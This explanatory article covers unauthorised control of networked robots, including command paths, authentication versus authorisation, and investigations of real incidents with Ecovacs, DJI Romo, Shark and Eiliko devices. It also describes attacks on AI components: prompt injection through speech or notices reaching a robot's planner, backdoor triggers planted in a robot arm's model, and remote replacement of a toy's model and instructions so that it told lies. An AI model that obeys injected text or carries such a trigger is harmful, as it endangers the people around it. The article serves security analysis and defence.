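# Unauthorised Control of Robots: Explaining Unexplained Commands and Keeping Strangers Out

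## What counts as unauthorised control, and how a command reaches a robot

Many robots in hospitals, industrial plants, warehouses and private homes take instructions over a network, and a person standing next to one often cannot see where its latest instruction came from. Unauthorised control occurs when a robot obeys a command or accepts a change from a source that had no right to give it. The source may be a criminal on another continent, a neighbour with a phone, or a technician at the manufacturer who did more than the customer allowed. The subject draws on computer security, which deals with who may use a machine, and machine safety, which deals with the harm a machine can do.

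A command channel is any route by which an instruction can reach a robot, whether an app, a server, a radio link or speech. The running example is an imaginary fleet of 50 wheeled delivery robots in one hospital, each moving at up to 1.5 metres a second.

### One order, from the app to the motors

A nurse uses an app to request a box of medicine from the pharmacy for ward 4. The request goes first to the maker's servers, the manufacturer's computers through which apps, updates and remote commands reach its robots. A well-built system checks identity most thoroughly here. Ubiquity Robotics' *Open RMF Advanced Guide* describes such a check for Open-RMF, free software that coordinates robots of different makes. The server checks every request for a login token, a kind of digital pass, and refuses the request if the token is missing, out of date or invalid. Otherwise, it reads the user's role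 to decide what that user may do. These checks don't establish who is holding the phone, so if the nurse leaves it unlocked on a trolley, anyone who picks it up can make the same requests as the nurse.

The server then writes an order and sends it to the robot's main computer. If the fleet follows VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a voluntary specification from the German car industry's association, the robot checks that the message is in the right format and that the order is new or a valid continuation of the one in progress. It also checks that it is idle, is close enough to the starting point, has the right map, and is in an operating mode that permits orders. It does not check who sent the order. VDA places cybersecurity outside the document's scope and leaves protection to the settings of the broker, the program that relays messages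 between server and robots.

The server may store rules about which robot can use which corridor, but it does not send those rules to the robots. It only leaves the forbidden corridors out of its own orders. A robot that received an order from somewhere else would therefore have no copy of the rules to check it against.

Even the tests that the robot does make depend on its firmware, the manufacturer's software installed on the robot, and can be relied on only as long as nobody has altered it. A person with root access (full control over a computer's software) can remove these tests.

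Next, the AI planner breaks the order into steps: leave the charger, call the lift, wait at the pharmacy, ask someone to load the box. The planner also takes in what the microphones and cameras pick up, so a sentence spoken in a corridor or printed on a notice can end up among its instructions. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for an instruction hidden in the speech, text or images an AI model processes, which the model then follows. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies on the security of humanoid robots and found that attacks through speech and gesture are well documented but tested defences are scarce. The planner can check whether a step is feasible, but it acts on the words behind that step without confirming that they came from someone entitled to give the order.

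The planner's steps reach the robot's other programs through middleware, the software that carries messages between them. This is commonly ROS 2, a widely used toolkit for building robots, running on a messaging standard called DDS. According to *SROS2* (2022), DDS by default lets any program join the exchange without proving its identity. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) repeats this in nearly the same words, so it doesn't count as a separate test. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) lists digital signatures that establish identity, policies on what each participant may do, and encryption against eavesdropping as available protections. But an engineer has to switch them on, and the Open Source Robotics Foundation (OSRF) documents a permissive setting under which a program whose security files are missing still starts, unprotected.

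At the end of the path, the motion controller turns a command such as "forward at one metre a second" into signals for the motors. It may check the command against limits on speed or joint angle. A safety filter, software that alters planned movements to prevent collisions, may also slow the robot near a person. Neither check covers where the command came from. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) notes that robots usually store their joint limits in a file on board, so an intruder who can rewrite the file can remove the limits. It also describes a robot that follows a person at a speed proportional to the distance between them. If a rogue tracking program falsely reports that the person is far away, the robot suddenly accelerates, although nobody sent it a command to do so.

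Somewhere along this route, the message stops carrying the nurse's identity. In general, an identity check at one layer does not automatically extend to the next (Sabouri, 2026, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*), but designers can extend it. According to OSRF, Open-RMF's server runs a separate secured middleware program for each user role, so a nurse's request enters the robots' network with only a nurse's permissions.

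Real robots also have ways in besides this one. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports that the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, has a motion controller, a Bluetooth service, a voice service that runs continuously, an update program, and links to cloud services and a phone app. If the hospital's robots had the same equipment, a command arriving by Bluetooth or through the microphone could bypass the login check on the maker's servers.

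### Who may give a command

Several parties can have a right to command the same robot, each within limits. A reasonable division for the hospital would look like this.

| Holder of authority | May legitimately | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Owner (the hospital) | Set routes, grant and withdraw accounts, take robots out of service | Disregard safety rules or patients' privacy |
| Operator (nurses and porters on shift) | Order, pause and cancel deliveries | Change speed limits or software |
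| Maker | Supply updates and repair faults | Drive the robots without the hospital's agreement |
| Remote support worker | Free a stuck robot by teleoperation, live control by a person at a distance | Go on driving once the job is done |
| Bystander | Ask the robot to wait or move aside, press the emergency stop | Give it a new destination |

Makers and customers divide authority over robots differently. In a threat model for a robot arm, Alias Robotics' *Case Studies* allows an ordinary user to start and control the arm, while an operator may also configure it and connect it to the factory network. Moulard and colleagues also give authority to a cloud service that sends commands automatically. An owner may have authority over a robot but be unable to exercise it because the maker has provided no means of doing so. Changi General Hospital in Singapore addresses this by requiring suppliers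 to provide the commands that let the hospital's own coordinating software control their systems in normal and emergency situations.

Two checks keep each party within its limits. Authentication means checking who or what is sending a command, and authorisation means checking whether that sender may give this command to this robot. For example, a nurse who is tired of slow deliveries might sign in with her own password and try to raise the top speed of robot 12. She passes authentication because she is who she claims to be, but the server refuses the command because her role covers deliveries and not settings. If the server had checked only her password, it would have made the change, and an employee using her own account would have exercised unauthorised control.

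Official notices do not always distinguish missing authentication from missing authorization. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, a US government advisory on the server behind a hospital delivery robot, uses the heading "missing authorization" for a flaw that let a stranger create administrator accounts without logging in. A related flaw in versions before 24 let such a stranger take control of the robots. Its entry in the CVE Program's public register of known software flaws, *CVE-2022-1070*, includes the label "missing authentication". (A CVE is a flaw's public identification number.) Readers of such notices can learn more from what the attacker needed than from the heading.

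### Four outcomes

Activation means starting a robot that is idle or switched off. An intruder can cause an unwanted activation with only a brief connection. For example, a robot might leave its charger at three in the morning and drive to an empty ward because someone sent a single order over its command channel. The sender can disconnect at once, since the robot completes the route by itself.

In a takeover, an outsider controls a robot's actions in real time, whether or not the operator loses control. A stranger who watches through a hospital robot's camera and steers the robot into the drug storeroom has taken it over, even if the nurse's app still works.

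Other intruders make a lasting change to the robot's software, AI model, memory or settings, which can keep working after they have gone. Surve and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers put altered firmware on the handheld panel of an industrial robot. The firmware survived a restart and showed the operator false information about what the robot was doing. In another experiment, researchers secretly altered the AI model controlling a robot arm so that it responded to a backdoor trigger, a word or sight that makes such a model behave differently. Ordinary objects set it off, and the arm otherwise worked normally. In the hospital, a false entry in the planner's memory saying that ward 4 has moved would send every later delivery to the wrong place, and a raised speed limit in the settings would affect every later journey.

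The remaining outcome is that the rightful operator can no longer reach the robot. An intruder might jam the radio link or switch the robot into manual mode, in which it rejects new orders under VDA's rules. Blocking fits the definition of unauthorised control less well than the other outcomes, because a jammer doesn't send the robot a command. It belongs here because it takes control away from the operator and can accompany a takeover.

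A blocked robot may keep moving. Under the same rules, a robot that loses its connection keeps its order and drives to the end of the stretch already released to it. If that stretch is 60 metres long, a robot at full speed drives on for 40 seconds, during which no cancellation can reach it. The specification calls cancellation unreliable even when the connection is up, because wireless messages get lost. Moulard and colleagues recommend commands that tolerate a lost link, such as a destination, which gives the robot a place to stop, instead of a speed.

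### Unexplained is not the same as unauthorised

A robot's movement is unauthorised if the source of the command had no right to give it, whether or not the observer knows why the robot moved. An unexplained movement, one whose cause the observer doesn't know, may still be authorised.

Several ordinary features of delivery robots look sinister to someone who does not know about them. The fleet software may interrupt a delivery to send a robot to its charger, so a robot that turns round in the corridor while carrying a patient's lunch may only be low on power. A porter may also use the robot's control panel to steer it out of the way, then return it to automatic control. In one of the operating modes that VDA defines, the robot keeps its order during such an intervention and resumes it immediately afterwards, so a visitor who arrives at that moment sees it set off with nobody near it. A visitor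 sees much the same thing when a support worker in another city frees a stuck robot.

Mistakes also produce movements that nobody intended. Moulard and colleagues list accidents as well as attacks in their table of threats. A user who misconfigures the robot by accident gets the maximum risk score of 15, the same as an attacker who changes the configuration on purpose, and a program that accidentally sends wrong data scores 13. The scores are engineers' judgements in a draft document, not counts of incidents, so they don't show which cause is more common.

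Conversely, an unauthorised movement can look routine, which makes it easier to miss. If someone uses a stolen login to order a delivery at two in the afternoon, along the usual corridor, everyone on the ward can explain the robot's movement even though nobody authorised it.

### What a body adds

Someone who breaks into an office computer can steal, falsify or destroy data, and someone who breaks into a robot can also use it to apply physical force. A robot of the example fleet that weighs 100 kilograms with its load has about 112 joules of kinetic energy at full speed (half the mass times the square of the speed). Sabouri calculates 225 joules for a 50-kilogram four-legged robot running at 3 metres a second, and considers that enough to injure a person severely. In the survey, wheeled robots range from 5 to 6,000 joules, so how dangerous a robot is depends mainly on its weight and speed.

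Robots also move, and fleet software commonly communicates with lifts and automatic doors, so controlling a robot can give someone passage through the building. A mobile robot is physically exposed too, because it works among people who can touch it, outside any locked server room. In a fleet, a wormable flaw lets one compromised robot compromise others without human help, and 50 robots with identical software would all share that flaw.

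A robot's cameras and microphones go wherever it goes, including rooms where patients undress. An intruder can use them to do harm without moving the robot, and the data may also go to someone other than an intruder. Mayoral-Vilches found persistent connections on the G1 that sent audio, visual and spatial data to outside servers without the user's explicit consent.

Disconnecting a compromised robot or switching it off, the usual first response to an intruder on an office network, may be dangerous because the robot stops suddenly. A four-legged robot has to balance continuously, and Sabouri warns that a delay of 50 milliseconds in its communications can make it miss a step on a staircase and fall. Only 15 of the roughly 130 works behind that survey report tests on four-legged robots, so such figures are better used as orders of magnitude than as design values. A wheeled robot can halt where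 it is, but it could block a fire door or a resuscitation team. An emergency stop is a control that brings a robot to a safe halt whatever it is doing. For some machines, that takes more than cutting the power, because a legged robot needs its motors to stay upright and an arm may need them to hold what it has lifted.

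## Working out why a robot moved: fault, hidden operator, maker or intruder

Suppose that robot 12 of the example fleet leaves its charger at three in the morning, drives to an empty ward and stops. A porter sees it, and nobody on the night shift remembers sending it. The robot may have malfunctioned. A technician may have left a test program running, or a support worker in another city may have been driving the robot without telling the ward. The maker may have sent a command, somebody may have staged the scene, or an intruder may be in control. All six causes would look the same to the porter, and a hospital that guesses wrong could send a compromised robot for a motor repair or call the police about a forgotten test.

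### Evidence that separates the explanations

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Fault codes or impossible sensor readings just before the movement; the movement returns when an engineer recreates the conditions | A complete, valid order that matches the whole route |
| Program left running | A schedule, script or old order that matches the movement; the movement ends when someone stops that program | No program or pending order on the robot or server that could produce the movement |
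| Undisclosed teleoperator | A support session at the same minute; steering commands arriving in a steady stream | Movement that continues with every link cut; complete support records with no session in them |
| Command from the maker | A message from the maker's servers just before the change; the same change in other customers' robots | No contact with the maker's servers, and no rule in the firmware that would have the same effect |
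| Staged event | Prior agreement between the people involved; a script; cuts in the film | Independent witnesses and records showing that the owner knew nothing |
| Intruder | A login from an unfamiliar account, device or place; commands that no authorised person can account for | A confirmed and authorised source for every command |

These explanations can overlap. If an intruder leaves behind a schedule that runs a week later, "a program left running" correctly describes what moved the robot, but someone still has to find out who put the program there. It helps to establish what made the motors turn before asking who was responsible.

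Cutting the robot's network connection is an easy test where it is safe to do so. If robot 12 keeps driving, nobody is steering it live over that connection. The order could still have come from outside before the cut, because the robot may be finishing a stretch already released to it. If the robot stops, that doesn't prove someone was steering it, because some robots are designed to halt whenever they lose their connection.

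Most of the evidence in the right-hand column depends on complete records, and an intruder with root access can delete entries from the robot's logs. Records on the hospital's router are harder for an intruder to reach. The maker's servers also hold useful records, but the maker is one of the possible culprits and decides what to release.

### Violent movement that looked like an attack

In a short video that spread on X in May 2025, a humanoid robot hanging from a crane in a factory began thrashing its arms and legs. It knocked over equipment and forced back the two men beside it, until one of them regained control by adjusting its support. Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, identified the machine as Unitree's H1 and, despite the headline, described the scene as an apparent test.

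The crane suggests a more ordinary cause. According to the technology site New Atlas, tethering an H1 at the head could cause violent corrective movements. A balancing robot measures its lean and moves its limbs to correct it. If a rope holds the robot by the head, the correction may not work, so the control program may repeat it with more force. The H1 weighs 47 kilograms and is as tall as an adult, so these movements can frighten people nearby.

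Another H1 thrashed about in a video later that year. According to VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, its handler, Cix Liv, wrote that the robot had "completely lost his mind" and asked people to make the clip go viral so that he could pay for repairs. He later blamed human error. Dynamic Business, an Australian business site, quotes the explanation that his team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. Such a policy is a trained program that controls all the joints together, and one trained on a standing robot would presumably rely on the floor pushing back.

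By Liv's account, the cause was somewhere between a malfunction and a program left running, because the software did its usual job in unsuitable conditions. This kind of mistake is plausible, since MyBotShop's *H1 User Manual* warns that starting the ROS 2 control software before the robot confirms it is in development mode can cause command conflicts.

Liv wanted publicity, which gave him a motive to stage or exaggerate the scene. VnExpress reports that he and his colleagues build technology for piloting fighting robots through headsets, so a hidden operator is also possible. But his explanation is specific, embarrassing to his own team and easy to check. An engineer could hang up the same robot behind a barrier, run the same program and see whether it thrashes. A tether or a badly timed program explains everything in either video that an intruder would.

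### Hidden operators and staged scenes

In undisclosed teleoperation, the operator is authorised to steer the robot, but the people nearby believe it is acting by itself. This may happen when a support worker steers a robot on a hospital ward and nobody thought to warn the ward. A company may also do it to make its robot look cleverer than it is. That misleads the audience, but it isn't unauthorised control if the robot's owner agreed.

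A robot's movements are a poor guide to whether somebody is controlling it. *H2 Whole-Body Motion Tracking Policy*, a control model for a humanoid, has one version for an operator with a headset and two hand controllers and another for replaying recorded motion clips. The developers offer it for simulation only and have never validated it on a real robot. Still, if closely related versions of one model can turn both live control and recorded clips into joint movements, the two could look much alike on film.

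Unplanned events are more informative. If a visitor drops a tray and the robot turns to look, it is unlikely to be replaying a fixed recording. An AI planner can react the same way, so the reaction doesn't prove that a human was at the controls. Network traffic is better evidence of a live operator, who has to keep sending commands, whereas a replay needs no traffic once it has started. A distant operator also needs pictures from the robot, but one standing across the street doesn't and may be using only a phone.

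In October 2026, Cologne police seized a humanoid robot and two mobile phones. According to The Free Press Journal's *Germany*, which cites the Associated Press, investigators were examining whether someone had controlled the robot in real time or programmed its movements beforehand. If somebody steered it live, the control app on a phone may have kept a connection history that matches the movements on film second by second. A stored routine would leave a file older than the event, which an examiner could replay to compare the joint movements with the film. Someone could also have watched the scene and pressed a button to start a stored gesture. An examiner who found only the file would then miss that a person had triggered the gesture live.

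The main question about a staged event is who agreed to it. A 2024 video appears to show one robot leading others away from a showroom in Shanghai. This was a performance or a test if the showroom's owner had consented, however the robots received their instructions, and a takeover if not, even if the people responsible meant it as a joke. To establish a takeover, an investigator would need records from the robots that followed, showing commands from the leader or its operator, and evidence of a flaw that let those commands through. The video provides neither, so the claim that one robot hijacked the others remains a rumour without them.

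### A robot that stopped after its owner blocked its reports

One recent dispute about a maker's command concerns a vacuum cleaner that stopped moving. The engineer Harishankar Narayanan noticed that his iLife A11 was constantly sending logs and usage data to its manufacturer. He hadn't consented to this, so he blocked the addresses that received the data but left the update servers reachable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum*. A few days later the vacuum stopped working. It ran normally at the service centre, then failed again at his home.

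Once the warranty had lapsed, the engineer took the machine apart. Polskie Radio's *Chinese robot vacuum bricked after blocking data, engineer says in privacy row* reports that he said he found a "kill" command in the logs at the exact moment the vacuum stopped working, and that it worked again when he reversed the command. That is good evidence against a worn-out part, which reversing a command wouldn't fix. Hackaday's *Robot Phone Home or Else* (2025) points out that the robot could send its reports from the service centre, which makes sense of what happened on its visits there.

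It is less clear who or what issued the command. 80 Level's *Programmer Discovers His Smart Vacuum Was Spying on Him* allows for either a manual act by the company or an automated script. A rule in the vacuum's own firmware could also have shut it down after too long without contact. In all three cases, the vacuum would work at the service centre and fail at home. A recording of the traffic through Narayanan's router at that minute could have narrowed down the cause. An incoming message would point to the maker's servers, while no message would point to the firmware or an earlier instruction.

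Narayanan also found software on the vacuum that allowed full remote control, and he believes it could serve as a remote shut-off. This shows that the maker could have shut the vacuum down remotely, but not that it did. These reports all rely on his own account. Tom's Hardware used the phrase "remote kill command" in its headline as if this were established, but it is the part of the story for which he has the weakest evidence.

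Whether this was unauthorised control depends on what the buyer had agreed to. Disabling a working machine because its owner blocked its data reports is neither an update nor a repair, and the division of authority suggested for the hospital would not allow it.

### Strangers in American homes

In May 2024 strangers took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuums in several US cities. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports at least three cases within a week, in Minnesota, Texas and California. One robot chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles. Five days later another shouted racial slurs at its owner in El Paso.

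The fullest account comes from Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota. His robot vacuum began making a noise like a broken-up radio signal, and when he opened the Ecovacs app he saw that somebody else was using its live camera and remote control. Thinking it was a glitch, he reset his password and restarted the robot. According to Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024), it started moving again almost at once, and a voice shouted racist obscenities at the family. Swenson switched it off and put it in the garage.

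A mechanical fault or a forgotten program would not easily explain what he saw in the app, since neither opens a camera feed from another person's account or device. A support worker would have had no legitimate reason to shout abuse. Similar reports from other states make a local prank or a staged scene unlikely, and the company found signs of an attack.

Ecovacs attributed the attack to credential stuffing, in which an attacker takes usernames and passwords stolen from other websites and tries them on a new one. Deccan Herald's *Robot vacuums hacked across US cities* reproduces a statement in which the company said that login attempts had reached 90 times the daily average. It said the attempts all came from one internet address, which it associated with an unusual device and location and blocked. It also said it had found no evidence that anyone had obtained passwords by breaching its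 own systems. The statement does not give the number of attempts that succeeded.

A password alone should not have been enough to reach the camera or the remote control, because a four-digit PIN protected both. But according to the researchers, only the app checked the PIN, so a technically able person in control of the app could make it report a correct entry to the server. Malwarebytes dates the demonstration of this weakness to 2023. Giese and braelynn presented their research on Ecovacs robots in *Sucking dust and cutting grass* that December, five months before the attacks. Kaspersky's *Ecovacs robot vacuums get hacked* suggests that a later talk by the same pair inspired the attackers, but the pair gave that talk in August 2024, three months after the attacks began.

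Global News' *Hacked U.S. robot vacuums are yelling racial slurs, chasing pets* also reports that Ecovacs issued a fix that one of the researchers called insufficient. In its December 2024 *Security Advisory*, the company acknowledged the flaw, credited the researchers and said that an app update and a server change had fixed it.

The company's account and the researchers' account are compatible. *CVE-2024-52327* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes the PIN flaw as one that only a logged-in attacker can use. An intruder could have logged in with a stolen password and then used the flaw to reach the camera. This is the most likely route, but Swenson had just changed his password, which should have locked out anyone relying on the old one. Perhaps the change didn't end sessions that were already open, or the intruder held a stolen login token, which Kaspersky says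 an attacker could intercept on an insecure network. The server's session records for that evening would show which happened.

### How much one unfamiliar login should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, shows how much a single finding should change an investigator's view. The figures here are illustrative rather than measured. They apply to robot 12, with the possible explanations reduced to three: a fault (including a forgotten program), a hidden operator (including the maker's staff) and an intruder. Before looking at any records, the hospital puts the probability of a fault at 90%, a hidden operator at 8% and an intruder at 2%.

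It then finds that an unfamiliar account logged in just before the robot moved. If the cause was a fault, the login would be a coincidence, with a probability of 0.001. A hidden operator would normally use a known account, so the probability in that case is 0.05. For an intruder it is 0.6, and not higher, because intruders also use stolen accounts that look familiar. Multiplying each explanation's starting probability by the probability of the login under that explanation, then dividing by the total of these products, 0.0169, gives the updated probabilities.

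| Explanation | Before | Probability of such a login | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 90% | 0.001 | 0.0009 | about 5% |
| Hidden operator | 8% | 0.05 | 0.0040 | about 24% |
| Intruder | 2% | 0.6 | 0.0120 | about 71% |

The intruder goes from the least likely explanation to the most likely, but there is still about a one in four chance that a support worker used an account the hospital didn't recognise. It is therefore worth phoning the support firm before anyone announces a break-in. If the firm finds no session, and it fails to record one session in ten, the hidden operator's product falls to 0.0004 and the intruder's share rises to about 90%.

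The answer depends heavily on the starting figures. If intruders cause only 0.2% of such movements and faults cause 91.8%, the same login implies a probability of about 20% for an intruder and about 65% for a hidden operator. A hospital whose support firm often creates new accounts should also raise the 0.05, which would make the login even less alarming.

### How strong the record is

Reports of compromised robots range from attacks on real households to videos with no explanation, so counting them together is misleading. The strongest grade of report is malicious use in the field, where someone used a robot against people who hadn't agreed to it. Among the cases examined here, only the Ecovacs attacks qualify. They were reported in three homes and were probably a single campaign. OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, classes one of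 these attacks as harm that occurred, although software wrote the summary and the OECD doesn't present it as its official view.

Accidental access is real access without hostile intent, as when the owner of a DJI Romo vacuum found that he could reach other people's machines. A demonstration shows that an attack works on a real robot under chosen conditions, but not that a criminal has used it. For example, the Australian broadcaster ABC hacked into an Ecovacs robot for its report on the attacks.

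A published flaw is even weaker evidence that someone has exploited it. For example, *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, from the US agency CISA, lists vulnerabilities that researchers reported and for which Ecovacs has released updates. Owners can use such a notice to see what to fix, but attackers may or may not have used the flaws already. The Shanghai video and the interpretation of the H1 videos as attacks count as rumour. The iLife case doesn't fit this scale well because no outsider was involved. It is one owner's detailed technical claim, which is better supported than a rumour but still needs independent confirmation.

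Official labels for a flaw can lag behind events or measure something narrower, so they may not show whether robots have been attacked. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-52327 (GCVE-0-2024-52327)* (2025), a Luxembourg copy of the public record, includes CISA's January 2025 assessment, which lists exploitation of the PIN flaw as "poc", or proof of concept. Eight months earlier, strangers had watched and steered vacuums that the PIN should have protected. CISA may have lacked proof that those intruders used this particular flaw.

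The small number of confirmed malicious cases is therefore a minimum. Swenson learned about his intruder because the intruder made a noise, and even then he first thought it was a glitch. Kaspersky says the total is unknown for the same reason, since someone who quietly watches through the camera may never attract the owner's attention. Owners who do notice may just unplug the machine, and a maker may tell them little. Swenson asked Ecovacs whether this had happened to other people, and says he never heard from the company about the PIN problem. News coverage doesn't fill the gap, because much of it repeats ABC's investigation and describes the same three vacuums.

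## Access through the maker's servers and user accounts

The intruders in the Ecovacs cases needed a working login for each household they reached. But if a maker's servers don't check which robots a user owns, one ordinary account can reach every robot the servers handle. In 2026 researchers found this flaw in two brands of robot vacuum, and even weaker protection behind a talking toy.

### How a robot behind a router receives commands

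A router in a home or hospital normally blocks connections that start from outside, so the robot has to open the connection itself. When it starts up, it contacts the maker's servers, proves its identity with a stored token or certificate, and keeps the connection open. The owner's app connects to the same servers from wherever the phone is. When the owner taps "start cleaning", the app sends the command to the server, which passes it to the robot over the open connection.

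Many makers use a messaging standard called MQTT for this. A broker sorts the messages into topics, which work like labelled mailboxes. Each robot publishes its status to its own topics and subscribes to another that carries its commands. Anyone who can subscribe to the status topics can read the robot's reports, and anyone who can publish to the command topic can send it commands. MQTT also allows wildcard requests, which subscribe a user to every topic that fits a pattern. Unless the broker limits which topics a user may request, one wildcard request can cover all the robots.

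The broker therefore has to check each time that the account is allowed to control that robot, as well as checking the login. If the broker skips this check, the robot can't catch the error, because the command arrives over its usual connection and in the right format. Encryption doesn't help either, because it keeps eavesdroppers from reading messages on their way to the server, and this intruder is a logged-in customer.

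Suppose the maker of the example fleet serves 200 hospitals with 50 robots each. If its servers check that a user's hospital owns the robot being controlled, a nurse's stolen password exposes only her hospital's 50 robots. If they check only that the user is logged in, the password exposes all 10,000, and an attacker who is already a customer can reach them from their own account.

An investigator would find nothing unusual in the hospital's login history, because the intruder used an account that wasn't the hospital's. Changing the hospital's passwords would not keep the intruder out for the same reason. The broker's records could show which account published to robot 12's command topic, but the hospital can use them only if the maker has kept them and releases them.

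### One vacuum's token, thousands of vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. With help from an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the app communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the token that identified him as his robot's owner. According to DroneXL (2026), DJI's message broker did not restrict which topics users could subscribe to, so any logged-in user could read the traffic from every device.

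Reported device counts range from about 6,700 to more than 10,000, but they are compatible because the highest includes portable power stations that used the same servers. VnExpress' *Được thưởng 30.000 USD sau khi tạo 'đội quân' 7.000 robot* says Azdoufal's computer found about 6,700 vacuums in 24 countries within nine minutes. Most headlines round this to 7,000. TBPN Digest's *Sammy Azdoufal found a master key in his DJI vacuum* (2026) puts the number of power stations at 3,000. A post reproduced in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* calls all 10,000 devices robots, which overstates the number that could move.

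Azdoufal read data from thousands of vacuums but demonstrated control only on a small scale. In those nine minutes he collected more than 100,000 messages, about 15 for each vacuum. The vacuums reported every three seconds, so each would send 15 messages in 45 seconds. The messages included serial numbers, the room being cleaned and obstacles along the way. He also used a 14-digit serial number to find a journalist's vacuum. According to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*, he could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% battery, and he produced an accurate map of the house while in another country.

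The evidence for live control is weaker. In The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, Azdoufal says he tested the remote control and the camera feed with a friend. Since the same check was missing for every vacuum, he could probably have steered many others, but there is no report that he did. Tom's Hardware's *Engineer receives $30,000 for exposing a vulnerability affecting 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners* goes further, reporting that he gained access to 7,000 live camera feeds.

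DJI designed the Romo to store room maps on the robot instead of on DJI's servers. That protected the stored maps, but Azdoufal could still follow a vacuum's reported movements and use them to build a floor plan.

DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that the company found the problem itself in late January and that two outside researchers later reported it. DJI released automatic fixes on 8 and 10 February. A spokeswoman told journalists that the flaw was fixed. Shortly afterwards, Azdoufal showed them thousands of vacuums still reporting to him. DroneXL explains that the first fix had not reached all of DJI's servers. A maker can therefore announce a fix in good faith while some of its robots are still exposed, and a customer should ask whether the fix covers every server.

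Other flaws took longer to fix. One let users view their own Romo's camera without entering its PIN, and DJI says it fixed this by the end of February. Another was so serious that The Verge withheld the details. DJI's blog post described the original problem as fully resolved, but the company told reporters that some fixes could take up to another month, according to 24tv.ua's *DJI заплатить 30 тисяч доларів чоловіку, який випадково хакнув 7000 роботів-пилососів*.

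### A certificate that worked on other people's vacuums

Shark's vacuums connected to Amazon Web Services (AWS) servers using certificates, which are digital identity documents stored on each robot. According to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), a researcher known as tokay0 took one vacuum apart and found that anyone with its certificate could send and receive messages on the channels of any Shark device in the same AWS region (a geographical group of Amazon data centres).

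A penetration tester quoted in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) called the vulnerability "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The certificate correctly identified the sender as a Shark vacuum, but the servers then let that vacuum send commands to other vacuums.

The possible damage was greater than in the demonstrations on the Romo because, Tom's Hardware reports, the commands ran with root access on the receiving vacuum. tokay0 used the certificate from one vacuum to take control of another, which showed that one customer's robot could control another's. He had bought both vacuums, so he did not touch a stranger's machine. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) adds that on models with the necessary hardware he could reach the live camera, the stored map and the Wi-Fi password.

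tokay0 also monitored a single AWS region for a day. Rogerson reports that over 1.5 million serial numbers turned up, and that about 674,000 devices, or 45%, replied to a message testing for the command feature. This is not a count of hacked vacuums, since tokay0 took control of only one. It suggests how many might have accepted a command in that region, but confirming it would have meant running commands in strangers' homes. It also leaves out Shark vacuums in other regions.

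tokay0 says that he reported the flaw to SharkNinja, the manufacturer, on 1 March 2026. The company acknowledged the report that month but had not fixed the flaw when he published his findings on 13 July, according to CyberInsider. He records the fix as arriving on 20 July, 141 days after his report and a week after publication. SharkNinja told Vacuum Wars, for its *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026), that it had "completely addressed" the problem. The researcher's own record supports this, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

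SharkNinja made the change on its servers, so owners didn't have to install anything. But the change couldn't protect any Wi-Fi passwords that had already been copied, so a cautious owner might still change theirs. Unitree also had to add an ownership check to its servers in July 2026, after a researcher used a gap there as one step in a Bluetooth attack on the G1.

### Changing what a robot does without steering it

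Eiliko is a pocket-sized companion robot made by the Chinese company Energize Lab. Azdoufal bought one a few months after his Romo discovery. It weighs about 230 grams, so an intruder could do little with its motors, but it holds conversations, often with children. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* describes how the robot sends speech to servers in Beijing, where software turns it into text and an AI model writes a reply. The servers then send the reply back as a synthetic voice.

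Some of these servers had no login check, a more basic failure than those at DJI and Shark. Azdoufal found that an outsider could replace the robot's AI model, its voice, the instructions that set its personality and the memories it used in conversation. The flaw that let outsiders change the model is CVE-2026-105038, which has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

A reporter for The Verge bought an Eiliko in August 2026 and let Azdoufal alter it remotely. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that the toy began calling the reporter Martha, falsely said that both parents had died in a car crash, and argued that the Earth was flat. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car, so some safeguards worked. In a later test it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands.

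These tests show that a stranger could rewrite a robot's behaviour, because the reporter owned the robot and saw the change happen. They don't show a change to the whole fleet. Azdoufal said that an attacker could alter all the active robots at once, which is plausible when one set of servers controls them all, but he didn't try it. The figure of about 68,000 active robots is an estimate. Company data that he obtained puts the number active within the past year between 61,500 and 68,000, out of about 171,000 ever produced.

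The same kind of change could affect the example fleet if its AI planner took its instructions from the maker's servers. Suppose an intruder adds an instruction to release a box to anyone who asks for it. Robot 12 receives an order from a real nurse and takes its usual route at its usual speed, but then hands the medicine to a stranger. The movement logs look normal because the intruder has sent no driving command. To find the cause, an investigator would have to compare the planner's model, instructions and memory with the versions the hospital approved.

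Azdoufal also found that other hackers had broken into an Energize Lab server in March 2026 through a Pakistani college's website on the same server. He described them as "one permission check away from replacing the firmware", but found no evidence that they had replaced it.

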